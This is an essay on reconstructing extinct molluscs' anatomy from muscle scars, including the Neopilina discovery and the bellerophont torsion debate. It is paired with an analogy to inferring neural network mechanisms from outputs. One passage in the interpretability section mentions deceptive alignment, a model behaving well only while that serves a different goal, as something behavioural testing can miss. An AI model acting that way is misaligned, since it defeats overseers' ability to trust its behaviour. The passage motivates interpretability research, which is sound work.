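# Inferring internal anatomy from muscle scars, and neural network mechanisms from external traces

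## How muscles mark a shell, and what counts as a mark on a neural network

A muscle scar is a pit, ridge, patch or furrow on an exoskeleton where a muscle was attached. Exoskeleton here means any hard outer covering that supports and protects an animal, including the shells of clams and snails and the jointed armour of crabs, insects and extinct trilobites. Flesh usually rots and hard parts often last, so palaeontologists have only the hard parts of most extinct shelled animals. Scars are among the few features of those parts that give direct evidence of the soft body. Palaeontologists use them to work out where muscles ran and which living animals a fossil was related to.

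People who study artificial neural networks face a similar problem. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers learned from examples, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Anyone with access can collect its outputs, but working out how it produced them is much harder. One approach is to reason backwards from output to mechanism, much as a palaeontologist reasons from scar to muscle. This comparison is an analogy, not an established technique of neural network research. It seems worth working through because some fossil inferences were later checked against direct evidence, such as a living relative or a specimen with its limbs intact, so there is a record of which ones were right.

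### How a muscle joins a shell or a cuticle

A mussel or a snail secretes its shell from the mantle, a sheet of tissue that lines the shell's inside. Most of the mantle just lies against the shell, and the soft body is attached only near the rim and at the muscles. Where a muscle attaches, the animal deposits a separate mineral layer, the myostracum. *Calcium trafficking in the mussel Mytilus galloprovincialis suggests conserved biomineralization pathways* (Ruiz-Villaespesa, Checa and colleagues, 2026) describes how tendon cells produce this layer at the adductor, the muscle that closes the two halves of the shell, and how collagen fibres anchor those cells by running into the mineral. *Microstructure and in-depth proteomic analysis of Perna viridis shell* cites a measurement on the American oyster in which the attachment withstood a pull of up to 10 kg.

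The attachment site looks different from its surroundings because the mineral there is different. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Characterization of the Myostracum Layers in Molluscs Reveals a Conservative Shell Structure*, cut up shells from five classes of mollusc and examined the attachment layer under an electron microscope. In all the present-day molluscs they examined, the layer consisted of upright columns of aragonite, one of the two common crystal forms of calcium carbonate, though the columns were less tidy in a chiton and a mud snail. The shell underneath varied, with mother-of-pearl in mussels, stacked sheets in scallops and oysters, and a plywood-like weave in some clams, and it could be either aragonite or calcite, the other common form. The attachment layer was usually 10 to 20 micrometres thick, but only 5 in one clam and over 200 in an ark shell. The same columns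 were present in a fossil ammonoid, from an extinct group with coiled shells, but absent in *Lingula*, a brachiopod whose calcium phosphate shell resembles a mollusc's.

So the layer is a fairly dependable sign that a muscle was there, but a much poorer sign of how the animal lived. *Correlation between nanomechanical properties and microstructural design concepts* compares a burrowing, a swimming and a stationary bivalve, and finds that mainly physical factors produce the layer's microstructure, whatever the animal's lifestyle.

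In the Pacific oyster the contrast is visible to the naked eye. An adult's shell is nearly all calcite, and the scar is a smooth patch of aragonite, lavender-white to dark purple, surrounded by chalky and layered shell. Lee, Jang and Kim (2011), in *Characteristics of the Aragonitic Layer in Adult Oyster Shells, Crassostrea gigas*, traced the aragonite below the surface. As the oyster grows, the muscle moves towards the rear. Fresh scar forms at its leading edge, and new shell covers the part it has left. A buried layer of aragonite about 10 micrometres thick therefore runs from the present scar back to the umbo, the beak that is the oldest part of the shell, while the scar on the inner surface marks only the muscle's most recent position.

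Arthropods, the group that includes crustaceans, insects and trilobites, attach their muscles to a cuticle of chitin and protein, which crustaceans stiffen with calcium. Žnidaršič, Mrak and colleagues (2012) traced this attachment in two species of woodlouse in *Exoskeleton anchoring to tendon cells and muscles in molting isopod crustaceans*. The muscle cell meets a tendon cell, here a modified skin cell, along a zigzag boundary that increases the contact area. Bundles of microtubules, which are stiff protein rods, run from the bottom of the tendon cell to the top, where fibres continue into the cuticle, so the muscle's pull reaches the skeleton. Before a moult, the fibres pass through the new cuticle, across a gap and deep into the old one, and they are probably the old cuticle's last anchors before the animal sheds it.

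### How scars survive, and what they leave out

An empty shell on the sea floor may fill with sediment. If the sediment hardens and the shell later dissolves or flakes away, an internal mould remains, which is a stone copy of the shell's inner surface with the relief reversed. A scar that was a slight hollow in the shell becomes a slight swelling on the mould. Peel and Berg-Madsen (2023) report in *Muscle attachment scars in helcionelloids from Denmark cast light on mollusc evolution* that most scars of early single-shelled molluscs are found on such moulds. Less often, the shell's interior survives and the scar is visible on it once the sediment is gone.

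The muscle scars of helcionelloids, the most common single-shelled molluscs of the early and middle Cambrian (very roughly 500 million years ago), survive mostly as copies in phosphate. Weak acid dissolves the surrounding limestone but not the phosphate, so a laboratory can free moulds only a millimetre or two long with very fine detail intact. On one such mould from the Danish island of Bornholm, Peel and Berg-Madsen saw about 15 swellings in side view and estimated about 25 in all, none much wider than 20 micrometres.

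Identifying such a swelling as a muscle scar is itself an inference. Moulds of this age also carry patterns of small polygons, which different researchers have attributed to skin cells, crystals or organic matter within the shell. A species from Greenland has two such patterns side by side. Peel and Berg-Madsen interpret one as a muscle scar and the other as probably an organic layer inside the shell. The two patterns have opposite relief, and the polygons of the supposed organic layer are two or three times larger.

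Scars are often missing. Peel and Berg-Madsen find it surprising that so few helcionelloids show any, given how finely phosphate copies a surface. In 1989 Missarzhevsky coined an informal name for the group because its members seemed to lack scars. Several species have since turned out to have them, so a blank inner surface is weak evidence that no muscle attached there.

A good scar on a shell shows where a muscle attached and roughly how large the attachment was, and several scars give a count. Muscles mark bone in a comparable way. *The appendicular myology of Stegoceras validum*, about a small dome-headed dinosaur, explains that surface texture shows where a muscle attached, the minimum size of the attachment and sometimes its type. But some muscles leave no visible texture, and others mark only part of the area they covered, so both the area and the count are lower bounds.

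Within those limits, the pattern of scars can matter a good deal. The scars of the Silurian mollusc *Tryblidium* match those of *Neopilina*, which zoologists first described from modern seas in 1957. Wakefield (1996), in *Variation in the adductor muscle-scar rosette of Darwinula cicatricosa*, calls scars the best indicator of soft-part form in fossils of one genus of ostracods, tiny crustaceans that live inside a hinged shell. He also shows that the pattern varies within a single species. Peel and Berg-Madsen recognise four groups of scar pattern among the helcionelloids, whose shells are mostly plain caps, so the outlines alone would not have shown the difference. They caution that a scar pattern depends on the muscle's mechanical job and the shell's shape as well as on ancestry, so two animals may have similar scars because their muscles pulled on similar shells.

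The gut, the heart and most other organs do not pull on the shell, so they usually leave no mark on it. In exceptional preservation, however, soft parts such as limbs, gut or muscle fossilise along with the hard parts. Deposits with many such fossils are called *Lagerstätten*. The Hooper Museum's *Soft Tissues* lists two uses for these fossils. They make the soft parts easier to reconstruct, and palaeontologists can sometimes use them in place of a living relative when making comparisons. It also warns that many ideas about how an animal lived depend on ideas about its soft tissue, so a mistake about the tissue grows as further conclusions are based on it. Such a fossil can also provide ground truth, which is independent knowledge of the internal arrangement that can be used to check an inference.

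### Filling the gaps from living relatives

Most fossils lack soft parts, and when the marks on a fossil aren't enough to reconstruct them, palaeontologists turn to living relatives. *The Extant Phylogenetic Bracket and The Importance of Reconstructing Soft Tissues* (Witmer, 1995) set out the standard method, which uses two living groups that sit on either side of the extinct animal on the family tree. For *Tyrannosaurus* these are birds and crocodilians. If both have some soft part, their common ancestor probably had it, and *Tyrannosaurus*, which descends from the same ancestor, probably had it too unless its own line had lost it.

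The level of an inference depends on how many of the living groups have the soft part and whether the fossil carries the mark that goes with it. A prime after the numeral means that the fossil has no such mark. *Arthrological reconstructions of the pterosaur neck*, which involved dissecting a caiman and seventeen birds, gives definitions that amount to the following.

| Level | Living groups with the soft part | Mark on the fossil | Example |
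|---|---|---|---|
| I | both | yes | eyeballs in *Tyrannosaurus*, whose skull has the sockets |
| II | one | yes | air sacs in its vertebrae, as in birds |
| III | neither | yes | horns in *Triceratops* |
| I′ | both | no | a four-chambered heart in *Tyrannosaurus* |
| II′ | one | no | warm blood in *Tyrannosaurus*, as in birds |
| III′ | neither | no | live birth in a giant sauropod |

Confidence falls from level I to level III, and within each level, an inference supported by a mark ranks above one without. Whether I′ is better or worse than II is less clear. *Wing Musculature Reconstruction in Extinct Flightless Auks* reaches level I for most muscles and notes which ones had only weaker support.

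Stevens (2013), in *The Articulation of Sauropod Necks*, restates the logic in steps. P is a property that does not fossilise, and O is a skeletal feature that does. First, one checks that O and P occur together in the living relatives, preferably because one causes the other. Then one looks for O on the fossil. If O is present and the link holds throughout the bracket, P has the best support the method can offer. Stevens is scathing about inferring P just because some living relatives have it, without checking for O. Even the full procedure yields only an informed guess, and Stevens quotes Witmer's modest aim to "constrain, not completely eliminate, speculation".

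The guess can be wrong. Until 2014 palaeontologists knew the dinosaur *Spinosaurus* only from fragments, and assumed it had the long, strong hind legs of its close relatives. Then a find that included hind legs showed they were relatively weak. Sometimes the bracket is little help. Palaeontology Online's *Patterns in Palaeontology* gives the example of ammonites, whose soft tissues are almost unknown and whose place on the tree doesn't clearly indicate what they looked like in life. The *Stegoceras* study treats the bracket as a good null model, a starting point to abandon when fossil evidence contradicts it, which seems about right.

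### When the marks settle a question

Let *h* be an animal's internal arrangement, and let *F* be the process that turns this arrangement into surface marks *s*, so that *s* = *F*(*h*). The palaeontologist has *s* and wants to know something about *h*. This is an inverse problem, because it requires reasoning from an effect back to its cause.

Usually many arrangements give the same marks. *H*(*s*) is the set of every *h* with *F*(*h*) = *s*. A question about the animal, such as how many gills it had, is a function *q*(*h*). The question is identifiable from *s* if *q* takes the same value for every *h* in *H*(*s*). If *q* takes several values, the most one can report is the list of values still possible, which statisticians call the identification region. *A general theory of identification* (2020) defines this region as the values consistent with the data and the assumptions, and treats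 what can be learned from data and how to learn it as separate questions. Better measurement helps with the second, but it cannot settle a question that the data cannot answer.

This example uses an invented mollusc with four candidate anatomies. In its simplest version, every muscle fixed to the shell leaves a scar, and nothing else does.

| Anatomy | Muscle pairs fixed to the shell | Other muscle pairs | Gill pairs | Scar pairs |
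|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a fossil has two pairs of scars. That rules out D and leaves A, B and C. All three anatomies have two muscle pairs fixed to the shell, so that number is identifiable. The number of gill pairs could be one or two. The total number of muscle pairs could be two or three, so we can be sure only that there were at least two. Another hundred specimens of the same species would not help with the gills, since each would have the same two pairs of scars.

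The answer depends on what one assumes about *F*. If some attached muscles leave no trace, as with *Stegoceras*, then a fifth anatomy is possible, in which three pairs are attached to the shell but only two leave scars. The same fossil then gives only a lower bound on the number of attached pairs, which had looked settled.

Knowledge of relatives enters as a prior, the probabilities one holds before looking at the marks. Suppose living relatives justify these probabilities for the four anatomies described earlier: 0.6 for A, 0.1 each for B and C, and 0.2 for D. The scars rule out D. Dividing the remaining probabilities by their total, 0.8, gives 0.75 for A and 0.125 each for B and C, so a single pair of gills has a probability of 0.875. Someone who began with equal probabilities would get two thirds from the same fossil. The extra confidence comes from the relatives, because in both cases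 the scars leave the odds between A and B unchanged, as both anatomies would leave the same marks.

Witmer's levels fit this picture reasonably well. At level I, the living relatives show what kind of tissue produces the mark, which is knowledge of *F*, and they also give a prior reason to expect that tissue. At level I′ there is no mark, so the inference rests entirely on the prior. A level III inference has a mark but no support from the bracket, so it depends entirely on general knowledge of how soft tissue shapes hard tissue.

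### Weights, activations, logits and circuits

A neural network's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, so they change from input to input. For example, suppose a unit receives the numbers 3 and 1 and has weights of 0.5 and −1. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results, which gives 0.5 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 0.5. Many networks then replace any negative result with zero. The outcome is the unit's activation, which feeds units in the next layer. Much of the arithmetic in a large network, which contains billions of weights, is of this kind.

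A language model is a network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Its last step gives every possible next token a raw score, the logit. A standard formula turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

With three possible tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same percentages, because a constant added to every logit cancels out in the fraction. In this small inverse problem, the probabilities determine the differences between the logits but not their absolute level.

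A circuit is a part of a network that is said to carry out a particular computation, such as working out which of two names should complete a sentence. Weights are numbers that anyone with the network's file can look up, but identifying a circuit means making a claim about what some of those numbers do together, and that claim can be wrong.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey mechanistic interpretability, the field that makes such claims. It studies a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. They point out that people design the training procedure but do not specify what the network learns from it. The result is a gap between what models do and what anyone understands about how they do it, which they call the interpretability gap. They worry mainly about safety, because training and testing based only on behaviour can miss deceptive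 alignment, in which a model behaves well for as long as that serves a different goal. In the terms used above, a trustworthy network and a deceptive one could both belong to *H*(*s*) for every test so far.

### Evidence from outside and from inside

External evidence about a neural network is anything we can collect without examining its internals. This includes the text it produces and, if the provider releases them, its logits. It also includes stated reasoning, the text in which a model describes how it reaches or reached an answer. Stated reasoning is still output, even though it can look like a view of the internals, so we need separate evidence to tell whether it matches the computation.

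Inside evidence consists of the weights, the activations, and the results of changing either. It can also be ambiguous. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe a line of work, most active between 2016 and 2019, in which researchers trained small classifiers to detect things like sentence length or grammatical category from a layer's activations. They note that this work found many kinds of information in networks, but they urge caution about what to conclude from its presence, because a network may carry a fact in its activations without using it.

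Muscle scars are informative partly because attaching a muscle to a shell produces the same columns of aragonite in most molluscs, which makes the scar fairly reliable evidence of its cause. It is far from clear that any particular pattern in a neural network's outputs is similarly reliable evidence of a particular circuit.

However, people who study networks can experiment, while a fossil's marks are fixed. An investigator can give a network any number of new inputs, and each output can rule out some of the internal arrangements that fitted the earlier ones. More than one arrangement may still fit every output, since, for example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes no output on any input. Nobody can remove a muscle from *Tryblidium* and watch how it moves, but an investigator with access to a network's internals can set an activation to zero, or copy one in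 from a different input, and see how the output changes.

The other difference is that the owner of a network can read every weight, as can anyone who downloads a model with published weights. A customer of a paid service usually sees only outputs. For the owner, *h* is in one sense not hidden, because it is stored in full on a disk. But the owner may lack a description of what the weights do, a bit like an anatomist with a list that gives every cell in an animal and its exact location but not which cells make up a gill.

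## Mollusc muscle scars that predicted a living animal, and others that remain disputed

In 1880 the Swedish palaeontologist Gustaf Lindström named *Tryblidium* from fossil shells about 430 million years old, found on the island of Gotland. The shell is a low cap, much like that of a limpet, a snail that clamps itself to shore rocks. Its inner surface has six symmetrical pairs of muscle scars, whereas a limpet has a single horseshoe-shaped foot muscle. For decades most palaeontologists still classed *Tryblidium* as a close relative of living limpets because the shells had a similar outline.

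In 1893 the American naturalist William Dall objected that it was unsafe to give *Tryblidium* a limpet's anatomy just because it had a limpet's shell. He had examined present-day deep-sea limpets whose shells were virtually identical but whose radulae, the ribbons of small teeth with which most molluscs scrape up food, were very different. Dall reasoned that fossil shells could be just as misleading, and that the risk would be greater for older fossils, whose animals were less like any now alive. Later work supports him. Peel, who co-wrote the Danish helcionelloid study, cites a count by Vermeij of more than 50 separate lineages of gastropods, the group that includes snails and slugs, that evolved a limpet-like shell.

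The symmetry of the scars also suggested to Dall that the organs had an unusual arrangement, perhaps like that of early chitons, which are flat molluscs with eight overlapping plates down the back. This guess turned out well, but he was wrong to think it almost inconceivable that *Tryblidium* had any close living relative. Expeditions collected shells of at least four such relatives before 1900, one of them off the Virgin Islands in 1869. Zoologists described three of the species as limpets, the mistake Dall had warned about.

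The German palaeontologist Wilhelm Wenz returned to the idea in 1938. He suggested that the paired scars were a very primitive feature, related to the repeated plates of chitons, and placed *Tryblidium* and its relatives in their own superfamily. Knight (1952), in *Primitive Fossil Gastropods and Their Bearing on Gastropod Classification*, extended the argument using *Archaeophiala*, a related fossil with unusually sharp scars, dark with pigment. The twelve scars form a ring, and the two at one end are larger than the rest. Each of these two seems to have three parts, so Knight counted six pairs of scars but allowed for eight pairs of muscles.

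He inferred from this ring that the animal had not undergone torsion, the half-turn during a snail's development that moves its anus and gills from the back of the body to above the head. The scars were completely symmetrical, and the ring left no gap at either end for the cavity that holds a snail's gills. He also inferred that the big compound scars marked the front, since repeated parts tend to be most modified near the head. He placed these fossils in their own order, Monoplacophora, beside the chitons.

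### What the dissection showed

The animals that would test these ideas had already been collected and preserved in alcohol when Knight's paper came out. The Danish research ship *Galathea* had trawled up ten of them, along with three empty shells, from a depth of 3,570 metres off Costa Rica on 6 May 1952, five months before the paper. Nobody studied them closely until the autumn of 1956, so Knight's conclusions were in print four years before anyone could check them. Henning Lemche named the species *Neopilina galatheae* in 1957.

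Lemche and Wingstrand published the full account two years later in *The Anatomy of Neopilina galatheae Lemche, 1957*. They cut two of the animals into thin slices and reconstructed the organs from these. The specimens were in poor condition. The animals had come up from water at 2 °C, the crew had washed them out of the mud with surface water at 28 °C, and several were crushed or torn. *Neopilina*'s shell is so thin that it shows no real muscle scars, so Lemche and Wingstrand mapped the cells that attach muscle to shell and compared this map with the scars of the fossils.

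| Feature | Inference from the fossil scars | Finding in *Neopilina* |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | No torsion (Knight) | Symmetrical body, with the anus at the rear |
| Front end | The end with the large compound scars (Knight) | Correct |
| Foot muscles | Six pairs, or perhaps eight (Knight) | Eight pairs |
| Relatives | Some link with chitons (Dall, Wenz) | Foot and nerves much like a chiton's, but a single shell built like a clam's or a snail's |
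| Gills | None | Five pairs |
| Kidneys | None | Six pairs |

The inferences about muscles and symmetry, on which scars bear most directly, were very accurate. Dall's "peculiar disposition" of the organs was broadly right but too vague for anyone to have drawn the animal from it. The radula, which Dall had trusted over the shell, would have been a poor guide, because *Neopilina*'s radula is more like that of some limpets than that of a chiton.

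The living animal differed from the fossil. The scars of *Pilina*, another of Lindström's Gotland shells, are much larger than the corresponding attachments in *Neopilina*, so *Pilina*'s muscles were far stronger, which fits its thick shell and life in shallow water. *Neopilina* swallows mud, but the scars of the muscles that pulled the radula are especially large in *Pilina*, and Lemche and Wingstrand concluded that the fossil animals probably scraped food from hard surfaces.

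Another living species, *Vema ewingi*, helped explain why six pairs of scars could represent eight pairs of muscles. In 1968 Robert Menzies stained the inside of one of its shells and counted six pairs of scars. Wingstrand cut up specimens of the same species and found eight pairs of muscles, as he reports in *On the Anatomy and Relationships of Recent Monoplacophora* (1985). Menzies had missed the hindmost pair and probably could not separate the two front pairs, which lie close together. This comparison is a rare direct test of counting muscles from scars, and it showed that the scar count was too low. Wingstrand thinks the large front scar in the fossils similarly combines the attachments of three foot muscles with those of muscles that work the mouth and radula. Five single scars follow it on each side. He adds that if *Neopilina* itself were a Cambrian fossil, it would certainly not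 show eight distinct pairs.

The other organs are harder to infer from muscle scars, because living monoplacophorans with the same eight pairs of foot muscles differ in the number of almost all their other paired organs. *Micropilina arntzi*, which is less than a millimetre long, has about half as many gills and kidneys as its larger relatives.

| Pairs of organs | *Neopilina galatheae* | *Vema ewingi* | *Micropilina arntzi* |
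|---|---|---|---|
| Foot muscles | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Kidneys | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Gills | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Reproductive organs | 2 | 3 pairs of ducts, one vestigial | 1 |

The eight pairs of muscles are compatible with three to six pairs of gills, so we can't determine the number of gills in *Tryblidium* from its main scars. A phylogenetic bracket with chitons as the second living group would not narrow the range, since chitons have many gills. The smaller scars might narrow it. *Pilina* has a row of about four beside each large scar, and Lemche and Wingstrand were fairly sure that one in each row belonged to a muscle that moved a gill, though they could not tell which one.

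### From repeated organs to a segmented ancestor

An earthworm's body is a row of similar units, each with its own muscles, nerves and excretory organs. Zoologists call this arrangement metamerism, or segmentation. Insects and crustaceans have a more modified form of it. Most molluscs are not segmented, and before 1957 zoologists disagreed over whether molluscs were most closely related to the segmented worms (annelids) or to the unsegmented flatworms.

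In *Neopilina*, Lemche and Wingstrand counted ten pairs of cross-connections between the main nerve cords, and found that the muscles, kidneys and gills followed the same spacing along much of the body. They argued that this repetition was so regular, and involved so many organs, that there was no reason to treat it as different from that of annelids and arthropods. Molluscs, annelids and arthropods could therefore share a segmented ancestor. The paired scars of *Tryblidium*, which Wenz had already linked to the repeated plates of chitons, now seemed to be traces of that ancestor's segmentation.

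The organ counts did not fit segmentation well. If a body develops by dividing into segments, and each segment produces its own set of organs, the counts should roughly match, or at least rise and fall together. In monoplacophorans the muscles stay at eight while the kidneys range from three to seven. This looks more like several organs multiplying separately. Critics also had a plausible reason for the multiplication. Chitons gain gills as they grow, and often have different numbers on the left and right. In 1965 Russell Hunter and Brown explained this by the animal's growing need for oxygen, without invoking an ancestral pattern. Monoplacophorans also seem to gain gills as they grow, since small specimens of an Antarctic species had four pairs where adults have five. The new gills appear at the front of the row, whereas annelids add new segments near the tail.

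Chitons have eight sets of foot muscles, like *Neopilina*, so both groups could well have inherited the repeated muscles from a common ancestor. But a chiton has only one pair of kidneys. The extra kidneys of monoplacophorans therefore probably evolved within their own lineage, and they are weak evidence about the ancestor of all molluscs.

Wingstrand still defended segmentation, and he had a good reply to the mismatched counts. Hardly any annelid or arthropod has a full set of organs in every segment, and many relatives of the earthworm have just two pairs of gonads. Requiring matching counts would therefore exclude many plainly segmented animals. He also pointed out that the extra gill, kidney and reproductive duct in *Vema* all sit at the front of their rows, each lined up with the next muscle along. The mismatch therefore does not refute segmentation by itself, but it does remove the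 main reason for believing in it, the supposed regularity of the whole pattern.

Luitfried von Salvini-Plawen called a diagram in the 1959 monograph falsified because it showed the first gill too far back. Wingstrand conceded that the gill was misplaced, but explained that he and Lemche had spread the organs out to keep them from overlapping on the page. He complained that Salvini-Plawen's corrected version put the gill too far forward, so that the gills no longer matched the kidneys.

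Better specimens also showed that some of the original observations were wrong. The 1959 account described a pair of large cavities under the back as a coelom, the type of body cavity that annelids have. Wingstrand found that they were enlarged pouches of the throat. He could not confirm the openings that he and Lemche had reported between the kidneys and the body cavity, except perhaps near the heart. Both mistakes had made *Neopilina* seem more like a worm than it was. A third made it seem less like one, because a single specimen appeared to have a spirally coiled larval shell, which was hard to reconcile with a symmetrical, segmented body. Every larval shell found since is a simple bulb, and the coil was probably a patch of repaired shell.

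Examining the gills did not make their function obvious. Lemche and Wingstrand thought they could work like those of other molluscs. In the 1970s Heinz Lowenstam filmed living animals and saw the gills vibrate, which no other mollusc's gills do. Lindberg and Ponder proposed in 1996 that the gills act as fans, and that the animal takes up oxygen mainly through its kidneys, which lie close by and have a rich blood supply. The published drawings of *Neopilina* show more than 25 blood connections to the kidneys and only ten to the gills. It is unknown whether the gills of the larger fossil species also acted as fans.

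In the most recent examination, *Inside out Monoplacophora* (2025), Ampuero and Sigwart scanned a newly collected *Neopilina galatheae* with micro-CT, which combines X-ray images taken from many angles into a three-dimensional model without slicing the animal. They found that the seventh pair of muscles is an asymmetrical double bundle. Lemche and Wingstrand had already noticed that part of this muscle's attachment was split. The kidneys are independent pairs with no connections between them. Ampuero and Sigwart regard it as long settled that the repeated organs are not true metamerism, though they note that nobody yet has data on how a monoplacophoran develops. Embryos would be the best test, because they would show whether the tissue divides into segments before it forms organs. They are very hard to get, because the animals live at depths of 175 metres or more and release their eggs into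 the water.

### Plain shells with different muscles inside

Dall's warning about shells applies more strongly to the helcionelloids, whose muscle scars were unknown in 1952. Knight thought it quite likely that *Helcionella* had six or eight pairs of foot muscles, because its shell resembled those of *Archaeophiala* and its relatives. He called these muscles hypothetical, but much of his account of snail evolution depended on them.

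Palaeontologists have since found scars in several helcionelloids, none of which has a ring of six or eight pairs. Peel first recognised two patterns, and Peel and Berg-Madsen later recognised four. *Vendrascospira* and *Hensoniconus* have two pairs of large scars on their sides. *Bemella* and *Figurina* have narrow bands along the back. *Anhuiconus* has a single scar that crosses the midline beneath the apex, and *Securiconus* seems to be similar. *Eotebenna* and *Yochelcionella* have scars clustered at the very top of the shell. Peel and Berg-Madsen interpret these patterns as evidence of at least four lineages.

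It is less clear how much researchers can infer from each pattern. *Yochelcionella* has two scars about 100 micrometres long, whereas *Eotebenna* has a cluster of tiny ones, so their scars are more alike in position than in pattern. Both genera have tall, narrow shells that grew upwards. Living tusk shells also have tall, narrow shells and attach their muscles at the top, so the position may reflect mechanics more than ancestry. Specialists can also disagree about the number of scars. Parkhaev saw three pairs in *Bemella*, but Li and colleagues argued in 2021 that two of those pairs are traces of a single pair.

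Shells can also mislead palaeontologists about what kind of animal made them. Palaeontologists had placed *Protowenella*, a strongly coiled Cambrian shell, among the helcionelloids, but in 2021 Peel reassigned it to the hyoliths, extinct animals with a conical shell and a lid. Researchers still disagree about which end of the shell was the front in true helcionelloids. Until they settle that, it will be difficult to say whether a scar at one end corresponds to the front or the back muscles of *Tryblidium*, or to neither.

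### Torsion and the bellerophonts

The same uncertainty about front and back is central to a much longer dispute over bellerophonts, extinct molluscs that lived from the late Cambrian to the Triassic. Their shells coil in a single plane, like a rolled-up hose, so the left side mirrors the right, whereas most snail shells coil to one side. Many have a notch or slit in the shell's edge, on the midline. Palaeontologists have had to work out from the shell whether the animal inside had undergone torsion, which would make it a gastropod.

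Torsion rotates the shell and the organs beneath it by half a turn and crosses the main nerve cords, but it does not by itself make the shell lopsided. Knight insisted that torsion and lopsided growth are separate processes, so an animal could have undergone torsion and kept a symmetrical shell. Because a symmetrical shell is still symmetrical after a half-turn, its shape alone cannot show which end the head lay under.

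Muscle scars seemed to offer a way round this. The many pairs in *Tryblidium* belonged to an animal without torsion, as the discovery of living *Neopilina* later confirmed. Knight thought that the number of pairs probably had to fall to one before torsion could begin. He relied partly on Doris Crofts's 1937 study of the abalone, a living snail with a low, open shell. In the abalone larva, one muscle develops before its partner and starts torsion by pulling. A single pair deep inside a coiled shell also suits a snail because muscles there can pull the head and foot all the way in.

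This gave palaeontologists a rule of thumb that many pairs of scars meant no torsion and one pair meant a gastropod. The first specimen they applied it to led to a disagreement. Wenz believed that bellerophonts were untwisted relatives of *Tryblidium*, and in 1937 he wrote to Knight to ask about their muscle scars. A search in Knight's laboratory turned up a fossil of *Cyrtonella*, a supposed bellerophont, with two pairs. Wenz, working from a photograph, mistook a faint secondary mark for a third pair. He saw the fossil as proof that bellerophonts had no torsion, and in 1940 he reclassified the whole group. Knight concluded from the same scars that *Cyrtonella* was not a bellerophont. A few years later he found the scars of two undoubted bellerophonts, *Bellerophon* and *Sinuites*, each with a single pair half a turn inside the shell.

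Knight had other reasons for calling bellerophonts gastropods. In living snails with a slit, the slit lets waste leave without washing over the head. An animal with its anus at the back would not need one, and he knew of no mollusc without torsion that had a slit. Many bellerophont shells are also very heavy, and without torsion the coil would have hung over the animal's head, an arrangement he described as "bordering indeed on the fantastic".

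Others have defended the opposing view, that bellerophonts were monoplacophorans. In 1976 John Pojeta and Bruce Runnegar classified as monoplacophorans nearly all the cap-shaped Cambrian shells, the coiled helcionelloids, and some if not all of the bellerophonts. They thought snails, clams and squids all descended from monoplacophorans, so an untwisted mollusc with a tall or coiled shell would not be surprising. The single pair of scars is weaker evidence against this view than it seems, because Knight's own account of snail evolution includes an untwisted animal whose shell had become so tall and narrow that it had room for only a few pairs of muscles, or perhaps one. If such an animal existed, one pair of scars cannot prove torsion.

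A third position came from Rollins and Batten's *A Sinus-Bearing Monoplacophoran and Its Role in the Classification of Primitive Molluscs* (1968), which describes sixteen specimens of *Sinuitopsis acutilira* from the Devonian of New York State. This coiled shell has both a deep notch of the kind that Knight took as evidence of torsion and three pairs of muscle scars, some partly fused, which by the usual rule indicate no torsion. One of the two signs therefore had to be unreliable.

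Rollins and Batten relied on the muscle scars of *Sinuitopsis* and stopped treating its notch as evidence of torsion. They reasoned that if it were a gastropod, most of its muscle pairs would have had to evolve after torsion for some special purpose. They also noted that it lacks the extra layer of shell that bellerophonts often have where the coil rests on the body. A furrow along the midline probably marked the end of the gut. On this interpretation, the notch was at the back, where it kept waste away from the gills. They suggested that such notches evolved before torsion, and that animals could survive torsion only because they already had the notch. Bellerophonts with a single pair of scars and the extra shell layer would still be gastropods, and others might be monoplacophorans.

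The idea is attractive, but it implies that gastropods arose from notched monoplacophorans several times, as Rollins and Batten acknowledged. They also could not convincingly explain what the muscles did. The muscles are not where a snail's retractors would be, and the shell is the wrong shape for an animal that clamps down like a limpet. The most serious problem is that the argument assumes several pairs of scars rule out torsion. That was a reasonable inference from *Tryblidium*, which has a low, cap-shaped shell, but it may not hold for a coiled shell like that of *Sinuitopsis*.

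Rollins later changed his mind. Harper and Rollins (2000), in *The bellerophont controversy revisited*, reported that all three positions still had supporters and had become entrenched. After comparing the fossils with living gastropods and monoplacophorans, they concluded that bellerophonts were gastropods. They also included the coiled and high-domed shells with several pairs of scars, the group in which Rollins and Batten had placed *Sinuitopsis*. They kept only the flat, spoon-shaped and cap-shaped forms as true monoplacophorans. If they are right, a gastropod could have several pairs of muscle scars, contrary to the old rule.

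Two years later, Wagner's *Likelihood Tests of General Phylogenetic Hypotheses* reached the opposite conclusion. It compared possible family trees for more than 80 Cambrian and Ordovician species by how probable each tree made the observed fossils, using dozens of shell and muscle features and over 700 dated occurrences. The best tree in which bellerophonts evolved twice, once near the base of the gastropods and once among the monoplacophorans, fit the data significantly better than the best tree with a single origin. But Wagner points out that the rival trees come from rival ideas about which features change easily and which are reliable signs of ancestry, so a test of the trees is also a test of those ideas. More fossils of the usual kind may therefore do little to resolve the dispute.

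The dispute can still be settled for individual species. In *Musculature and asymmetry in a Carboniferous pseudo-bellerophontoidean gastropod (Mollusca)*, Peel (2001) examined a supposed bellerophont from Britain with a thick, symmetrical adult shell and one well-preserved pair of scars. The earliest part of the shell, formed when the animal was young, is asymmetrical. The animal was a snail from a slit-bearing group that still has living members, and its shell had grown into the shape of a bellerophont. This shows that an animal with torsion can have a symmetrical shell with one symmetrical pair of scars, but not whether all animals with such shells and scars had torsion.

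Opinion has shifted towards classifying *Bellerophon* as a gastropod. Peel and Berg-Madsen point to a similar pair of scars, which Peel described in 2019, in Ordovician shells that coil to one side like those of ordinary snails. These scars suggest that the single pair in *Bellerophon* is a gastropod feature. They are much weaker evidence that shells like *Sinuitopsis* belonged to gastropods.

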